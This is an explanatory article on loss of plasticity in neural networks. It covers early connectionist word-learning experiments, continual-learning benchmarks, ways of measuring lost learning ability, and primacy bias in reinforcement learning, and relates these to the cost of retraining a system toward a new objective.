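# Loss of plasticity in long-trained neural networks and the cost of learning new objectives

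## What loss of plasticity is and why it matters for changing a system's objective

Loss of plasticity is a decline in a neural network's ability to learn new things, caused by earlier training. The network may still perform its old tasks well, but when it is trained further, it learns more slowly than it once would have or ends up performing worse than a new network trained on the same data. Psychologists who used small networks to model word learning described the effect around 2000. Machine learning researchers found it again from 2020 on, in image classifiers and reinforcement learning agents, and more recently in language models.

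### How networks learn

A neural network consists of units arranged in layers. Each unit receives numbers from the units below it, multiplies each by a weight (the adjustable strength of that connection), adds up the products and passes the sum through an activation function, a fixed curve that determines the unit's output. The logistic function, common in older networks, maps any sum to a value between 0 and 1. The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, turns negative sums into 0 and leaves positive ones unchanged. What a network has learned is stored in its weights, which start out as small random numbers.

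Training changes a network's weights. The developer chooses a loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the wanted ones. Gradient descent finds which direction of change in each weight would lower the loss, moves the weight a small step that way, and repeats this many times. Backpropagation is the procedure that computes those directions, layer by layer. Reinforcement learning doesn't need a known right answer. The system, usually called an agent, acts and receives a reward, a number that rates the result, and training shifts the weights toward behaviour that collects more reward in total. Here, the system's objective means the loss or the reward, since that is what training pushes the system toward.

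Large language models are trained in several phases. In pretraining, the long first phase, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous general collection. Developers then fine-tune it more briefly on a smaller dataset, for a particular application or to meet policy and safety goals, and often add reinforcement learning on human judgements of its answers. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) point out that developers then freeze the weights before release. When a lot of new data arrives, developers usually discard the network and train another from scratch on the old and new data together. The researchers noted that each retraining of a large language model may cost millions of dollars in computation.

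### Plasticity and forgetting

Plasticity is a network's ability to learn from new data or a new training signal within a given training budget. The definition includes the budget because a network that learns slowly might still succeed with enough training. In *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of the field, Klein, Luther and colleagues (2024) found no agreed definition in the literature and proposed one that covers most of the others. It compares a network trained on a sequence of tasks with a network that starts from fresh random weights and receives the same training on the last task alone. The fresh network's loss on that task is subtracted from the old network's, and a positive difference means the earlier tasks harmed the old network's ability to learn the last one.

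A network can also do badly on a new task because it is too small, regardless of its training history. *Preserving Plasticity in Continual Learning via Dynamical Isometry* (2026) accounts for this by measuring the gap between a network's loss and the lowest loss that any setting of its weights could achieve. Only the part of this gap that training fails to close efficiently counts against plasticity.

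Catastrophic forgetting, long the better-known problem, is a different failure in which a network loses old skills while learning new ones. French (1999), in *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*, traced it to the single set of shared weights that also lets networks generalize, since new learning has to change the same weights that store the old.

A small example shows the difference between forgetting and loss of plasticity. Suppose a network that has learned to tell cats from dogs is then trained to tell ships from trucks, with a fixed number of passes through the pictures. A fresh network given the same training gets 90% of unseen ship and truck pictures right. If the old network also reaches 90% but now confuses cats with dogs, it has forgotten something but kept its plasticity. If it reaches only 80%, it has lost plasticity, whether or not it can still tell cats from dogs.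 It might also reach 95%, because some of what it learned about outlines helps with ships. Researchers call this transfer.

The same training history can produce both forgetting and hardening, and which one appears depends partly on whether the old material stays in the training set. *Age of Acquisition Effect*, a study of schoolchildren's reading and of neural networks, describes this pattern for words. A new word can erase an old one that drops out of training when the new one comes in, but if training continues on both, the old word keeps its advantage for a long time. Mermillod, Bugaiska and Bonin (2013), in *The stability-plasticity dilemma*, place forgetting and hardening at opposite ends of one continuum, from too much plasticity to too much stability. This picture is helpful, but I would not call it a law, because it doesn't rule out a network whose updates damage old skills and still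 fail to produce new ones.

When someone changes a system's objective, lost plasticity means the new objective takes more training. Forgetting during that training also destroys abilities that were the reason to keep the old system.

### Trainability and generalization

"Learning the new task" can mean two things. Trainability is the ability to fit the new training data, which shows as a falling training loss. Generalization is the ability to do well on unseen examples afterwards. Researchers have used the word "plasticity" for both. *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks* (2024) notes this and uses the word to mean trainability, but both usages still appear in the 2026 literature.

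A network that cannot usefully update its weights will do poorly on both training data and unseen data. *Activation Function Design Sustains Plasticity in Continual Learning* (2025) stresses that a network may also keep improving on its training data without generalizing to new cases. The standard example is a 2020 experiment by Ash and Adams, in which networks that started from already trained weights (a warm start) learned faster but generalized worse than networks that started from random weights. The training loss alone would have suggested that the earlier training had helped.

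Suppose a developer retrains an assistant to decline some category of request. If the network has lost trainability, the training loss stalls and the developer notices immediately. If only generalization has suffered, the loss falls normally and the assistant declines every request in the training set, but it still complies when a user phrases the request differently. The second case is more worrying for changing a system's objective because the developer can't detect the failure from the training run.

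Neither kind of decline has to be permanent. According to *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks*, a network can drift into a region where learning is slow and later escape from it.

### The early experiments

The first demonstrations came from psychologists studying how people learn words. Adults recognize and produce words they learned early in childhood faster than words they learned later, and psychologists wanted to know whether this "age of acquisition" effect needed a special explanation. In *Age of acquisition effects in adult lexical processing reflect loss of plasticity*, Ellis and Lambon Ralph (2000) trained networks by backpropagation on one set of patterns, then added a second set while continuing to train on the first. The networks learned the second set less well. Forgetting did not cause this difference, because training on the first set never stopped.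 Ellis and Lambon Ralph concluded from the activity of the networks' internal units that plasticity had gradually fallen, leaving the networks less able to distinguish late items from one another than early ones.

In *The Early Word Catches the Weights*, Smith, Cottrell and Anderson trained a small network to reproduce 200 random patterns, all present from the start rather than introduced in stages. They found that the later the network mastered a pattern, the higher that pattern's final error (a correlation of 0.749 over ten runs). This correlation may not reflect lost plasticity, because some patterns may simply be harder, and a network with perfect plasticity would also learn hard patterns late and poorly. Smith and colleagues' preliminary analysis suggests this explanation, since the network tended to learn the patterns that most resembled the rest of the set first.

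*Age of Acquisition Effects in Word Reading and Other Tasks* (Zevin and Seidenberg, 2002) is the most instructive of the early papers because it shows both the effect and how to make it disappear. The networks learned to turn spellings into sounds. In the first simulation, 108 of the 2,891 English words in the training set followed special schedules. Some appeared often early and rarely late, and others the reverse, with nearly equal totals (198 presentations on average against 196). The early words had lower error at first, but the two groups had the same error by the end of training. A second simulation with oddly spelled words such as BEIGE and PHLEGM gave the same result.

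For the third simulation, Zevin and Seidenberg cut the training set to 68 short words in two lists that shared almost no letters or sounds in the same positions. One list included COB and HOG, and the other included BAD and PANE. This time the order of training mattered. The network needed 270 presentations of each late word to get it right, compared with 242 for each early word, and its final error was 1.13 on late words and 0.74 on early ones, although total exposure was again equal. When they rearranged the lists so that every letter and sound occurred on both, the late words no longer had a lasting disadvantage, and the network needed only 52 presentations to learn each one, compared with 262 for each early word.

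So with the same amount of practice, the same kind of network learned late material about five times faster than early material when the two overlapped, and slightly worse when they didn't. These networks were tiny (40 hidden units in the last two simulations), so the dependence on overlap matters more than the size of the effects, which means little for modern systems.

Zevin and Seidenberg also described a mechanism. With the logistic function, the change that backpropagation makes to a weight is proportional to *a*(1 − *a*), where *a* is the unit's activation. At *a* = 0.5, typical of a network with small random weights, that factor is 0.25. Training on targets of 1 and 0 drives activations toward those extremes, and at *a* = 0.99 the factor is about 0.01. The unit then passes on about one twenty-fifth of the correction it would have passed on at the start, even when its output is badly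 wrong, a result they called entrenchment.

If this account is right, stopping the factor from reaching zero should help. Mermillod and colleagues reported that adding a constant of 0.1 to it removed the age effect in their networks, but Ellis and Lambon Ralph had still found the effect after a similar change. Mermillod and colleagues suspected that differences in the training sets explained the disagreement, but did not settle the question.

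### The rediscovery

Machine learning took little notice for nearly two decades. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, the preprint of their journal paper, count the psychology experiments as evidence of lost plasticity but only as "tantalizing hints", because the networks were shallow and used neither ReLU units nor current training algorithms. (They list Zevin and Seidenberg among those who showed the loss, which is true of one simulation in four.)

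After Ash and Adams, Berariu and colleagues reported in 2021 that more stages of pretraining led to worse final performance, though the effect was small. In 2022, Nikishin and colleagues showed that early learning could harm later learning in reinforcement learning agents, which they called primacy bias. Lyle and colleagues showed the same year that some agents lost the ability to fit new functions. Dohare and colleagues thought none of this evidence was conclusive, partly because a reinforcement learning agent's behaviour determines what data it sees, so it is hard to distinguish poor learning from poor data.

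Their own test used image classification, where that problem does not arise. They trained a network on 2,000 tasks in a row. Each task was to tell apart two kinds of object in pictures from the ImageNet collection, and the pairs were drawn at random so that the tasks did not get harder on average. Accuracy on unseen pictures fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the last. That is about the accuracy of a linear network, which has no activation functions and is therefore far less capable.

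### Why this bears on changing an objective

Developers sometimes find out late that they trained a system toward the wrong objective. The reward may have favoured answers that please users over correct ones, or the developers' goals may have changed since. They can then train a new system from scratch or retarget the old one, which means training it further to pursue a different objective while keeping its abilities.

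If long training reduces a network's ability to learn, a system becomes harder to retrain for a new objective the more its developer has already optimized it. *Local Redundancy* (2026) argues more generally that in modern training, where fine-tuning, alignment and continual updates follow one another, damage done in an early phase hampers the later ones. According to *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026), continued optimization can make a network harder to adapt even while its training loss improves, so the developer may get no warning.

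It is at least as natural to expect the opposite. A system that has learned more has more to draw on, so it should learn every later task more easily, including a new objective. Zevin and Seidenberg's overlapping lists are a small example of this, and the practice of pretraining a model and then fine-tuning it relies on the same expectation.

Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, trained language models on a repeating cycle of eight languages and periodically tested how efficiently a copy could learn Vietnamese. For most of the models, more training first made Vietnamese easier to learn and later made it harder, and this reversal came later in larger models. Their largest model had 314 million weights, not counting its embedding table, which is small by current standards, so the result does not establish whether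 a given commercial system has reached the point where more training makes new learning harder.

Both expectations can also be true at once, depending on the comparison. A heavily trained model might learn a new objective far faster than a fresh network but more slowly than its own checkpoint (a saved copy of its weights) from halfway through training. The fresh network is the right comparison for a developer deciding whether to start over, while the halfway checkpoint is the right one for judging whether the second half of training reduced the model's ability to learn new objectives.

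Most of these experiments also differ from the practical case because their new tasks mostly introduce new material, such as different pictures, words or languages. A new objective can keep the same material and change which responses count as good. Klein and colleagues' definition covers this kind of change, since it lets the loss function differ between tasks, and one common laboratory test comes close to it by shuffling the labels on images the network has already seen. It is unclear whether a language model trained for months to please its users would behave like a classifier with shuffled labels.

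## How to measure lost learning ability

To show that a network has lost plasticity, a researcher has to compare how well it learns now with a baseline. The baseline can be the same network's learning on earlier tasks, a fresh network's learning on the current task, or an earlier checkpoint's learning on the current task. Each comparison needs its own experiment, and the three can give different results for the same network.

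The researcher also has to choose a score. Final accuracy is the share of unseen examples that the network gets right after it has used up its training budget. Average online accuracy instead follows the network while it learns. *NeuMoSync* (2026), which introduces a method for keeping networks adaptable, defines it as the mean accuracy over all the batches of a task:

average online accuracy = (a_1 + a_2 + … + a_M) / M

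A network's average accuracy on a task is (a_1 + a_2 + ... + a_M)/M, where a_i is its accuracy on the i-th batch of training examples and M is the number of batches. Suppose two networks both finish a task of 100 batches at 90%. One stays at 50% for the first 10 batches and then jumps to 90%, so its average is 86%. The other stays at 50% for the first 80 batches, so its average is 58%. Their final accuracy is the same, although the second network trained on eight times as many batches before it improved.

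### A long sequence of equally hard tasks

The most direct experiment is to train one network on many tasks in a row, without reinitializing it, and score it on each. If the tasks are equally hard, a falling score means the network has become worse at learning. This design became widely known through Continual ImageNet, a sequence of image classification tasks that Dohare and colleagues built for their 2024 paper.

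The researchers drew pairs of classes from a set of 1,000, each with 700 pictures, which gives about half a million possible tasks. They trained the network on each task with 250 passes through 1,200 pictures, then tested it on 200 others. They ran the whole sequence 30 times with different pairs and averaged the results. Every training method they compared went through the same sequences, so no method got easier tasks than another.

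On early tasks the networks classified up to 88% of the test pictures correctly (89% in the preprint), but their accuracy later fell to about the level of a linear network at every step size tried. The step size, or learning rate, sets how far each update moves the weights. At the largest of the three step sizes reported, the network did best on the first two tasks and later sank below the linear network. At the smaller two, accuracy first rose from task to task, then fell, and ended only slightly above the linear network.

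The linear network is a useful baseline because it cannot lose plasticity in this test. The researchers reset the weights into the two output units to zero at every change of task. A linear network has no other weights, so it starts every task from scratch.

In the preprint, the old network still reached 77% accuracy, while guessing between two classes would give 50%, so it had not stopped learning. Its error rate had roughly doubled, from 11% to 23%.

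Measuring only final accuracy can also miss a difference in learning speed. On the 5,000th task, a network trained with continual backpropagation, which keeps reinitializing a few little-used units, ended only slightly more accurate than a newly initialized network. But it reached its best accuracy after about 10 passes through the training images, while the new network needed about 125.

Continual ImageNet takes too much computation to test many variations, so Dohare and colleagues also used permuted MNIST. MNIST is a collection of 60,000 small pictures of handwritten digits. The researchers made each new task by choosing a random rearrangement of the pixels and applying it to every picture. The rearranged digits look like noise to a person, but a network can learn them as easily as the originals, because the networks in this test don't use information about which pixels are neighbours.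 The tasks are therefore equally hard by construction, whereas Continual ImageNet tasks are equally hard only on average.

The standard network had three hidden layers of 2,000 units and was trained on 800 tasks in sequence. It saw each picture once per task and received no signal when the task changed. Its score on each task was its online accuracy over all 60,000 pictures. Across a range of step sizes, accuracy rose over the first tasks and then fell steadily.

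The researchers then compared networks with layers of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 units. The smaller networks lost the most plasticity, but even the largest lost some. The comparison covered only 150 tasks, mainly because the largest network took so long to train. The results therefore show that larger networks decline more slowly early on, but not how far the largest would have fallen by task 800.

The researchers also varied how often the task changed, from every 10,000 images to every million, while keeping the total at 48 million. Accuracy fell across tasks even at the slowest rate, where the network trained on a million images for each of 48 tasks. The decline therefore cannot be explained by the network having too little time to learn each task.

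A falling accuracy curve is easier to interpret than a flat one, because a network that learns every task equally badly also produces a flat curve. According to *NeuMoSync*, several methods designed to preserve plasticity stopped accuracy from declining over a long sequence of tasks, but accuracy under those methods stayed low throughout. The level of the curve therefore matters as much as its slope, especially for judging whether a network can still learn a particular new task.

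### Comparison with a network trained from scratch

The 2020 warm-start experiment by Ash and Adams compared two ways to train a network when data arrives in instalments. After training a network on the first instalment, a developer can continue training it on all the data collected so far, or train a fresh network on the same data. Ash and Adams found that the old network generalized worse than the fresh one, even though it got the same training plus a head start on the first instalment.

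They also found training settings that closed the gap, but those settings seemed to use up the time that the warm start should have saved. The comparison therefore has to include training time as well as final accuracy. Without a fixed limit on training time, a developer can make an old network match a fresh one by training it for as long as the fresh one would need, which removes the advantage of starting from the old network.

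The task stayed the same throughout this experiment, and the later data were of the same kind as the earlier data, so the difficulty of switching to a different problem can't explain the lower accuracy.

Dohare and colleagues extended the comparison to CIFAR-100, a set of 60,000 small images in 100 classes. They trained an 18-layer residual network, in which some connections skip layers, to distinguish 5 classes, then 10, then 15, and so on up to 100. The old classes stayed in the training set each time, so forgetting could not explain a poor result.

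Telling 100 classes apart is harder than telling 5 apart, so accuracy would fall in this experiment even if the network kept all its plasticity. The researchers therefore trained a fresh network at every stage, with the same settings and on the same classes, and reported the difference in accuracy between the two. Both networks made 200 passes through the data at each stage. By the end of the last stage, the old network had made 4,000 passes, most of them through smaller sets of classes, and the fresh network had made 200.

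The old network was more accurate than the fresh one at first, but it fell behind after 40 classes, and the gap kept growing. With all 100 classes in the training set, the old network was 5% less accurate. The researchers compare this to the loss from removing a major technique such as batch normalization (rescaling each layer's signals during training). The old network already used batch normalization and several other standard techniques.

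If the researchers had stopped at 30 classes, they would have concluded that earlier training helps, which would have been correct for a developer who planned to stop there. But whether earlier training helps or hurts depends on how much of it there has been, so a comparison at one point gives little idea of the trend.

The researchers also checked whether classes that arrived late had lower accuracy than classes that arrived early, and found no correlation. In the early word-learning experiments, by contrast, late items were learned less well. The damage to the CIFAR-100 network affected old and new classes alike. A test on only the newest classes could not have shown whether low accuracy came from that damage or from the difficulty of those classes.

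The difference in performance between a long-trained network and a fresh one reflects both the benefits and the damage from earlier training. A long-trained network that outperforms a fresh one at 20 classes may already have lost some of its ability to learn, but still be ahead because it recognizes useful shapes.

The comparison also requires a fresh network of the same size, and often many. Dohare and colleagues estimated that a convincing demonstration takes a thousand to ten thousand times the computation of training one network, and concluded that a systematic study of large language models was not feasible. A researcher with a large trained model therefore needs a test that takes less computation.

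### A probing task on copies of checkpoints

The test that requires fewer resources compares a network with earlier versions of itself. The researcher chooses a probing task that will never be part of the main training. At intervals during training, the researcher saves a checkpoint, trains a copy of it on the probing task for a fixed number of steps and records how well the copy learns. The researcher then discards the copy, and the main training continues unaffected. Because the probing task is the same every time, the researcher doesn't need to find many equally hard tasks. A researcher who has kept old checkpoints can also run the test after training has ended.

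Measuring lost learning ability by training a copy of the network takes extra computation. In a study of language models learning a cycle of languages, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues trained a copy on 5 billion tokens (pieces of text) after every 40 billion tokens of ordinary training, so the main schedule of probes alone increased the amount of training by an eighth.

They scored each probe by the area under the validation-loss curve, or AUC. While the copy learns, the researcher repeatedly measures its loss on held-out text of the same kind and plots the result against the number of training steps. A copy that learns quickly has a curve that drops early, so the area beneath it is small. Since models of different sizes start from different levels, the researchers expressed each area as a percentage change from the same model's first probe:

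100 × (AUC_k / AUC_1 − 1)

AUC_k is the area under the curve at probe k. The result is negative if the model now learns the probing task better than it did at the first probe, and positive if it learns the task worse.

In an invented example, three 400-step probes have areas under the loss curve of 1,000, 985 and 990, so their average losses are 2.5, 2.4625 and 2.475.

| Probe | AUC | Calculation | Change from first probe |
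|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 100 × (1,000 / 1,000 − 1) | 0% |
| 2 | 985 | 100 × (985 / 1,000 − 1) | −1.5% |
| 3 | 990 | 100 × (990 / 1,000 − 1) | −1.0% |

The change from 985 to 990 counts as lost plasticity because the training between the second and third probes made the model a slightly worse learner, although it still learns the task better at the third probe than at the first. A developer who kept the second checkpoint would do better to start from it, and one who kept only the first and third would do better to start from the third.

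Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues date the start of the loss from the lowest point of the curve, after smoothing it over three neighbouring probes. The curve climbs back above zero later, but that point has no special meaning because zero is only the model's ability at the first probe. In their study, the first probe came after a full cycle of training, so zero doesn't represent a fresh network.

A rise of half a percentage point is also so small that it could be due to chance in which training examples the copy saw. To rule this out, a researcher would repeat the probe with different samples or check whether the rise continues over many probes.

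The area also combines how much the model already knows about the task with how fast it learns, which is another weakness. Suppose one copy's loss falls in a straight line from 3.0 to 2.0 over the 400 steps, giving an area of 1,000. Another copy's loss falls in a straight line from 2.6 to 2.2, giving an area of 960. The second copy gets the better score, although its loss fell by only 0.4, compared with 1.0 for the first.

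Another measure is the share of its starting loss that the copy removes within a set number of steps. *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes this definition from earlier work by Lyle and colleagues. By this measure the first copy removes 33% of its loss and the second 15%, which reverses the ranking. The second copy is still the better choice for someone who only needs good performance on the new task soon, because its loss is lower for most of the training. The new ranking is more useful for judging how readily the weights still change.

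Scores divided by the starting loss aren't comparable across checkpoints, because the starting loss changes from one checkpoint to the next. *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning* avoids this by building the probing task from the network's current outputs. The targets are those outputs plus small random offsets that have passed through a sine function, so every checkpoint starts at about the same distance from its targets. This probe tests only small adjustments to what the network already does, so a network could pass it and still learn poorly on an objective that requires very different behaviour.

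That limit applies to probing in general, since the result holds only for the task the researcher chose. A copy that learns a new language quickly can take in new material, but it may not adapt as quickly to a new objective. To test that, a researcher needs to train the copy on a changed reward or changed labels.

### What spoils a measurement

Each of these procedures can falsely indicate a loss of plasticity or miss a real one, and most of these errors come from a few sources.

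Differences in task difficulty are the most obvious confound. If later tasks happen to be harder, scores fall even if the network learns as well as before. Continual ImageNet pairs classes at random, which removes any trend in difficulty, but one pair can still be much easier than the next, so Dohare and colleagues plotted averages over 50 tasks at a time. Where the difficulty must change, as with the growing number of classes in CIFAR-100, comparison with a fresh network trained on the same data shows how much of the fall is due to difficulty.

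Transfer can hide a loss of learning ability, as in the early stages of the CIFAR-100 experiment, and differences in transfer can look like a loss. When Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues probed their models more often, they found that the language a model had just studied affected how well it then learned Vietnamese, their probing task. Models learned Vietnamese more easily after English than after any other language, and less easily after Japanese. These differences were often larger than the loss they wanted to measure. They therefore probed only after Russian, Chinese and German, which help about equally with Vietnamese.

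Some tasks pair inputs with random labels, which the network can only memorize, to prevent transfer from earlier tasks. Some transfer may still occur. *NeuMoSync* reports that its network became better at memorizing random pairings over successive tasks, and interprets this as a skill in forming new associations that carries over from one task to the next.

A less obvious problem is that old output heads can make a network seem to have failed to learn. A head is an output unit for a particular class, and many experiments add new heads with each task while keeping the old ones. A network that first learned cats and dogs and is now learning ships and trucks may recognize a ship well enough, yet still output "cat" because the old cat head responds more strongly. In 2018, Chaudhry and colleagues reported a loss of plasticity in a network that grew new heads in this way, but Dohare and colleagues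 point out that the loss was minimal when Chaudhry's team removed the old heads at the start of each task. In Continual ImageNet, Dohare's team used only two heads and set their incoming weights to zero at each task change. They admit that this is not ideal either, because it signals to the network when a new task has begun, and they avoided it in their other experiments.

The optimizer, the procedure that turns gradients into weight updates, can also retain information from earlier training. Adam, the most common optimizer in reinforcement learning, keeps two running averages for each weight, one of recent gradients and one of their squares. It divides the first by the square root of the second to set the size of the update. With the usual settings, the first average adapts in about 10 steps and the second in about 1,000.

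Suppose the gradient for some weight has long been 1, and a new task raises it to 10. Ten steps later, under Adam's default settings, the running average of the gradient has climbed to about 6.9, while the square root of the running average of the squared gradient has reached only about 1.4. The update is then almost five times its normal size, which can damage the network just as it starts the new task. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues reset the optimizer at the start of every task, so any loss of learning ability they measured had to come from the weights. A developer who will begin retraining with a fresh optimizer should also reset it before probing, or the probe will include a problem that the real retraining would not have.

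An untuned learning rate can distort any of the comparisons. On Continual ImageNet, the network trained at the rate that did best on the first two tasks ended below the linear baseline, and at other rates performance peaked at a different point in the sequence. A researcher who tries only one rate may be measuring how well that rate suits the network, so researchers should try several. For a fair test, they should also tune the rate separately for the old network and for whatever it is compared with. This is easy to overlook because researchers usually tune on fresh networks. For example, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues chose the rates at which their smallest and largest models best learned English from scratch, and interpolated for the sizes in between. If an old network learns best at a different rate, tuning would remove part of its measured loss of plasticity.

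Finally, the sequence may be too short. Chaudhry and colleagues used ten tasks, and the CIFAR-100 network did not fall behind until after the eighth group of classes. Networks often improve over the first few tasks, so a short sequence can make plasticity appear to grow. Conversely, a loss seen after 2,000 tasks won't necessarily affect someone who plans to retrain a network once. Dohare and colleagues don't expect methods that preserve plasticity to bring large gains when a developer pretrains a network and then fine-tunes it, because the network learns only a small number of tasks.

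### Abrupt and gradual changes of task

In Continual ImageNet and permuted MNIST, one task stops and an unrelated one begins with the next image. Changes in the world are seldom so abrupt. Word meanings, for example, shift over years, and the old and new senses coexist for a while, as with "sick" in the sense of "excellent". A sceptic can therefore object that the abrupt switches cause the loss of plasticity, and that it would not occur in networks in ordinary use.

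In *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, Liu and Mou (2026) kept the tasks the same and changed only how one task gave way to the next. In one test, a network had to memorize random labels for MNIST pictures, and each new task gave the same pictures new random labels. In the gradual version, Liu and Mou faded out the old label over a series of small steps, then faded in the new one. For example, a picture labelled "3" starts with 100% of its label weight on "3". After 10 of 50 steps, 64% is on "3" and 4% is on each of the other nine classes. At the halfway point, all ten classes have 10% each, and the weight then shifts to the new label.

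Fading labels works only when the old and new tasks share the same images. For tasks that rearrange pixels, Liu and Mou blended the old and new versions of each image. When the old and new images didn't correspond, they mixed examples from both tasks, starting with all old examples and ending with all new ones. They also created two text tasks, memorizing random strings and working out a cipher, for a small language model reduced to a single layer block.

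With abrupt switches between tasks, the plain network's training accuracy on random MNIST labels fell from 100% to chance within 50 tasks. Gradual switches largely prevented this and did at least as well as the best of four established remedies for lost plasticity. The results were averages over five runs.

The most informative part of the study varied how gradually each task changed into the next. With an abrupt switch (a step size of 1), accuracy dropped sharply after 20 tasks on random MNIST and after 12 on the cipher. A single intermediate step helped somewhat, and more, smaller steps helped further. With 50 steps per switch, accuracy stayed nearly perfect. Because the network, pictures and labels were the same throughout, this is good evidence that abruptness causes much of the damage in benchmarks of this kind. These benchmarks probably exaggerate how much accuracy a network would lose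 in a slowly changing environment.

Liu and Mou's experiments are limited evidence that gradual change prevents plasticity loss. Even with gradual change, the network lost a little plasticity on random MNIST after task 35. The pixel-rearranging test covered only 100 tasks, compared with 2,000 in Continual ImageNet, and abrupt switches there reduced test accuracy by only about 10%. A loss that takes hundreds of tasks to build up would not have appeared in these experiments, so gradual change may have delayed the loss without preventing it.

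Fading the labels also makes the network unlearn its confident old answers before it learns new ones, because halfway through it trains on labels that give every class equal probability. This unlearning might make the next task easier even if the labels changed abruptly. It can't explain all of the benefit of gradual transitions, since mixing old and new examples skips this step and still worked well on the language tasks. An experiment that switched abruptly to uniform labels, then abruptly to the new ones, would show how much of the benefit comes from unlearning and how much from gradual change.

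Liu and Mou prove that, under certain conditions, gradient descent will follow the minimum of the loss through any number of small changes. The loss can be pictured as a landscape in which each setting of the weights has a height, and training moves the network downhill into a basin. If a new task changes the landscape only slightly, the network is still in the same basin and can follow the lowest point as it moves. An abrupt change may leave the network in a poor basin that it can't escape.

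The proof's two main assumptions are that the basin curves upwards on all sides and that each small change acts like a slight stretching or turning of the space of weights. Such a change moves the minimum without raising it, so the proof assumes that a solution as good as the old one is always available nearby. That is a large part of what the sceptic would need to establish. Liu and Mou acknowledge that the assumptions about the shape of the landscape may not hold for all real tasks.

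There is also evidence that networks lose learning ability without abrupt task switches. Dohare and colleagues trained a network on strings of bits in which one bit occasionally flips and stays flipped, so the inputs drift slowly while the rule that connects them to correct answers never changes. Over 3 million examples, the network's error fell at first and then rose. They repeated this with six activation functions and 100 runs of each setting, and the error rose every time. With ReLU, it rose to the level of a linear network. The learning network had only five hidden units and the network that generated the answers had 100, so the smaller network had to keep readjusting a rough approximation. A larger network might not need to do this.

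Networks can lose plasticity without abrupt task switches, although such switches can make the loss much worse. Warm starts can cause a loss even though the task never changes. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues also found a loss in three of their smaller language models when they trained them on an unchanging mixture of languages.

Developers usually replace one reward with another between training runs, an abrupt change that is closer to the shuffled labels than to a slowly drifting language. They could instead make the change gradually by keeping the old training signal and using it alongside the new one for a while. Liu and Mou recommend their blending methods for tasks that change abruptly, and blending has worked on arbitrary labels that a network memorized over a few hundred passes. These experiments don't show whether it would help when the new objective contradicts a preference that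 a model acquired over a long training run.

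## Loss of plasticity in reinforcement learning

Researchers decided when the task changed in the image experiments, but a reinforcement learning agent's own learning changes the data it trains on and the targets it trains toward, even when its environment stays the same. The agent can therefore lose plasticity while working on one fixed problem.

### Where the changes come from

At each step, an agent observes the current situation, called the state, and picks an action using a rule called its policy. A simulated robot with an untrained policy falls over almost at once, so nearly all its data come from falling. After some training it can stand, and its data come from standing, and later from walking. Each time the policy improves, the network receives inputs it has rarely seen.

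The answers change too. Many agents learn a value function, which predicts how much reward will follow a given action in a given state. The true total may take a long time to arrive, so the agent usually trains its prediction toward an estimate, or target, which it builds partly from its own next prediction. In Q-learning, a common method of this type, the target is

target = r + γ × max Q(s′, a′)

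Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the next state, and Q(s′, a′) is the predicted value of taking action a′ there. The maximum runs over all available actions, and γ is a discount factor slightly below 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. Suppose r is 0, γ is 0.99 and the best prediction for the next state is 5, so the target is 4.95. If more training raises that prediction to 8, the target for the same action in the same state becomes 7.92. By contrast, the label on a picture of a ship in an image classifier's training set stays "ship". Lyle, Rowland and Dabney (2022), in *Understanding and Preventing Capacity Loss in Reinforcement Learning*, describe value learning as a long sequence of prediction problems, with a new one each time the agent finds a source of reward or revises an estimate.

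Many agents also reuse old data. They store each transition (a state, the action taken, the reward and the next state) in a replay buffer and train on random samples from it. Suppose the buffer keeps everything and the agent draws 256 transitions after every step. Over a million steps, it draws the transition from step t about 256 × ln(1,000,000 / t) times. It therefore trains about 1,770 times on the transition from step 1,000, when it still acted poorly, which is about ten times as often as on the one from step 500,000.

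The replay ratio is the number of updates per step. Developers often raise it to learn more from each interaction, since interactions with a real robot are slow and expensive, and this increases the reuse of early data. A buffer also steadies training by mixing new data with plenty of old data, so Dohare and colleagues expect loss of plasticity to matter most in systems with small buffers or none.

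### Primacy bias

Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022), in *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested the effect of training an agent too much on its first experiences. They trained a simulated four-legged robot to run using soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that trains one network to choose actions (the actor) and another to predict their value (the critic).

SAC normally makes one update per step. In a condition called heavy priming, the agent collected 100 transitions and then made 100,000 updates on them, a thousand times the usual number. Normal training then resumed, but the agent still had not recovered after almost a million new transitions.

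Nobody would train an agent this way, as the researchers acknowledge, so the experiment doesn't show how much harm ordinary training does. It also doesn't show whether the agent behaves so badly that it collects data too poor to learn from, or whether the data are good enough and the network can't learn from them.

To find out whether the agent lacked useful data or couldn't learn from them, Nikishin and colleagues trained SAC on the same task with 9 updates per step, a setting at which it performed poorly. They then started a fresh agent with the same settings, using the failing agent's data as its initial replay buffer. Over ten runs, the fresh agent's total reward per attempt rose quickly and approached the best achievable on the task. The failing agent had evidently collected useful data but couldn't learn from them.

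The fresh agent later collected its own data too, so the old data might not have been sufficient alone. Still, both agents made 9 updates per step, but the original agent made its first updates on a handful of transitions, while the fresh agent made them on a large, varied buffer. Heavy reuse probably harmed the original agent because it had so little data at the start.

Nikishin and colleagues found a similar failure on a task with sparse rewards, in which an agent had to swing a pole upright on a moving cart. One agent made no progress, although it had reached the goal in about 2% of the attempts in its buffer.

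If overfitting to early data is the cause, raising the replay ratio should help up to a point and then hurt. *AltNet* (Maheshwari, Raisbeck and da Silva, 2026) reports this pattern for SAC. After 500,000 steps, the average return (total reward per attempt) was 191 at a replay ratio of 1, 294 at a ratio of 8 and 162 at a ratio of 32. At 300,000 steps, however, the agent with a ratio of 32 was ahead of the one with a ratio of 8, so the exact figures deserve little trust.

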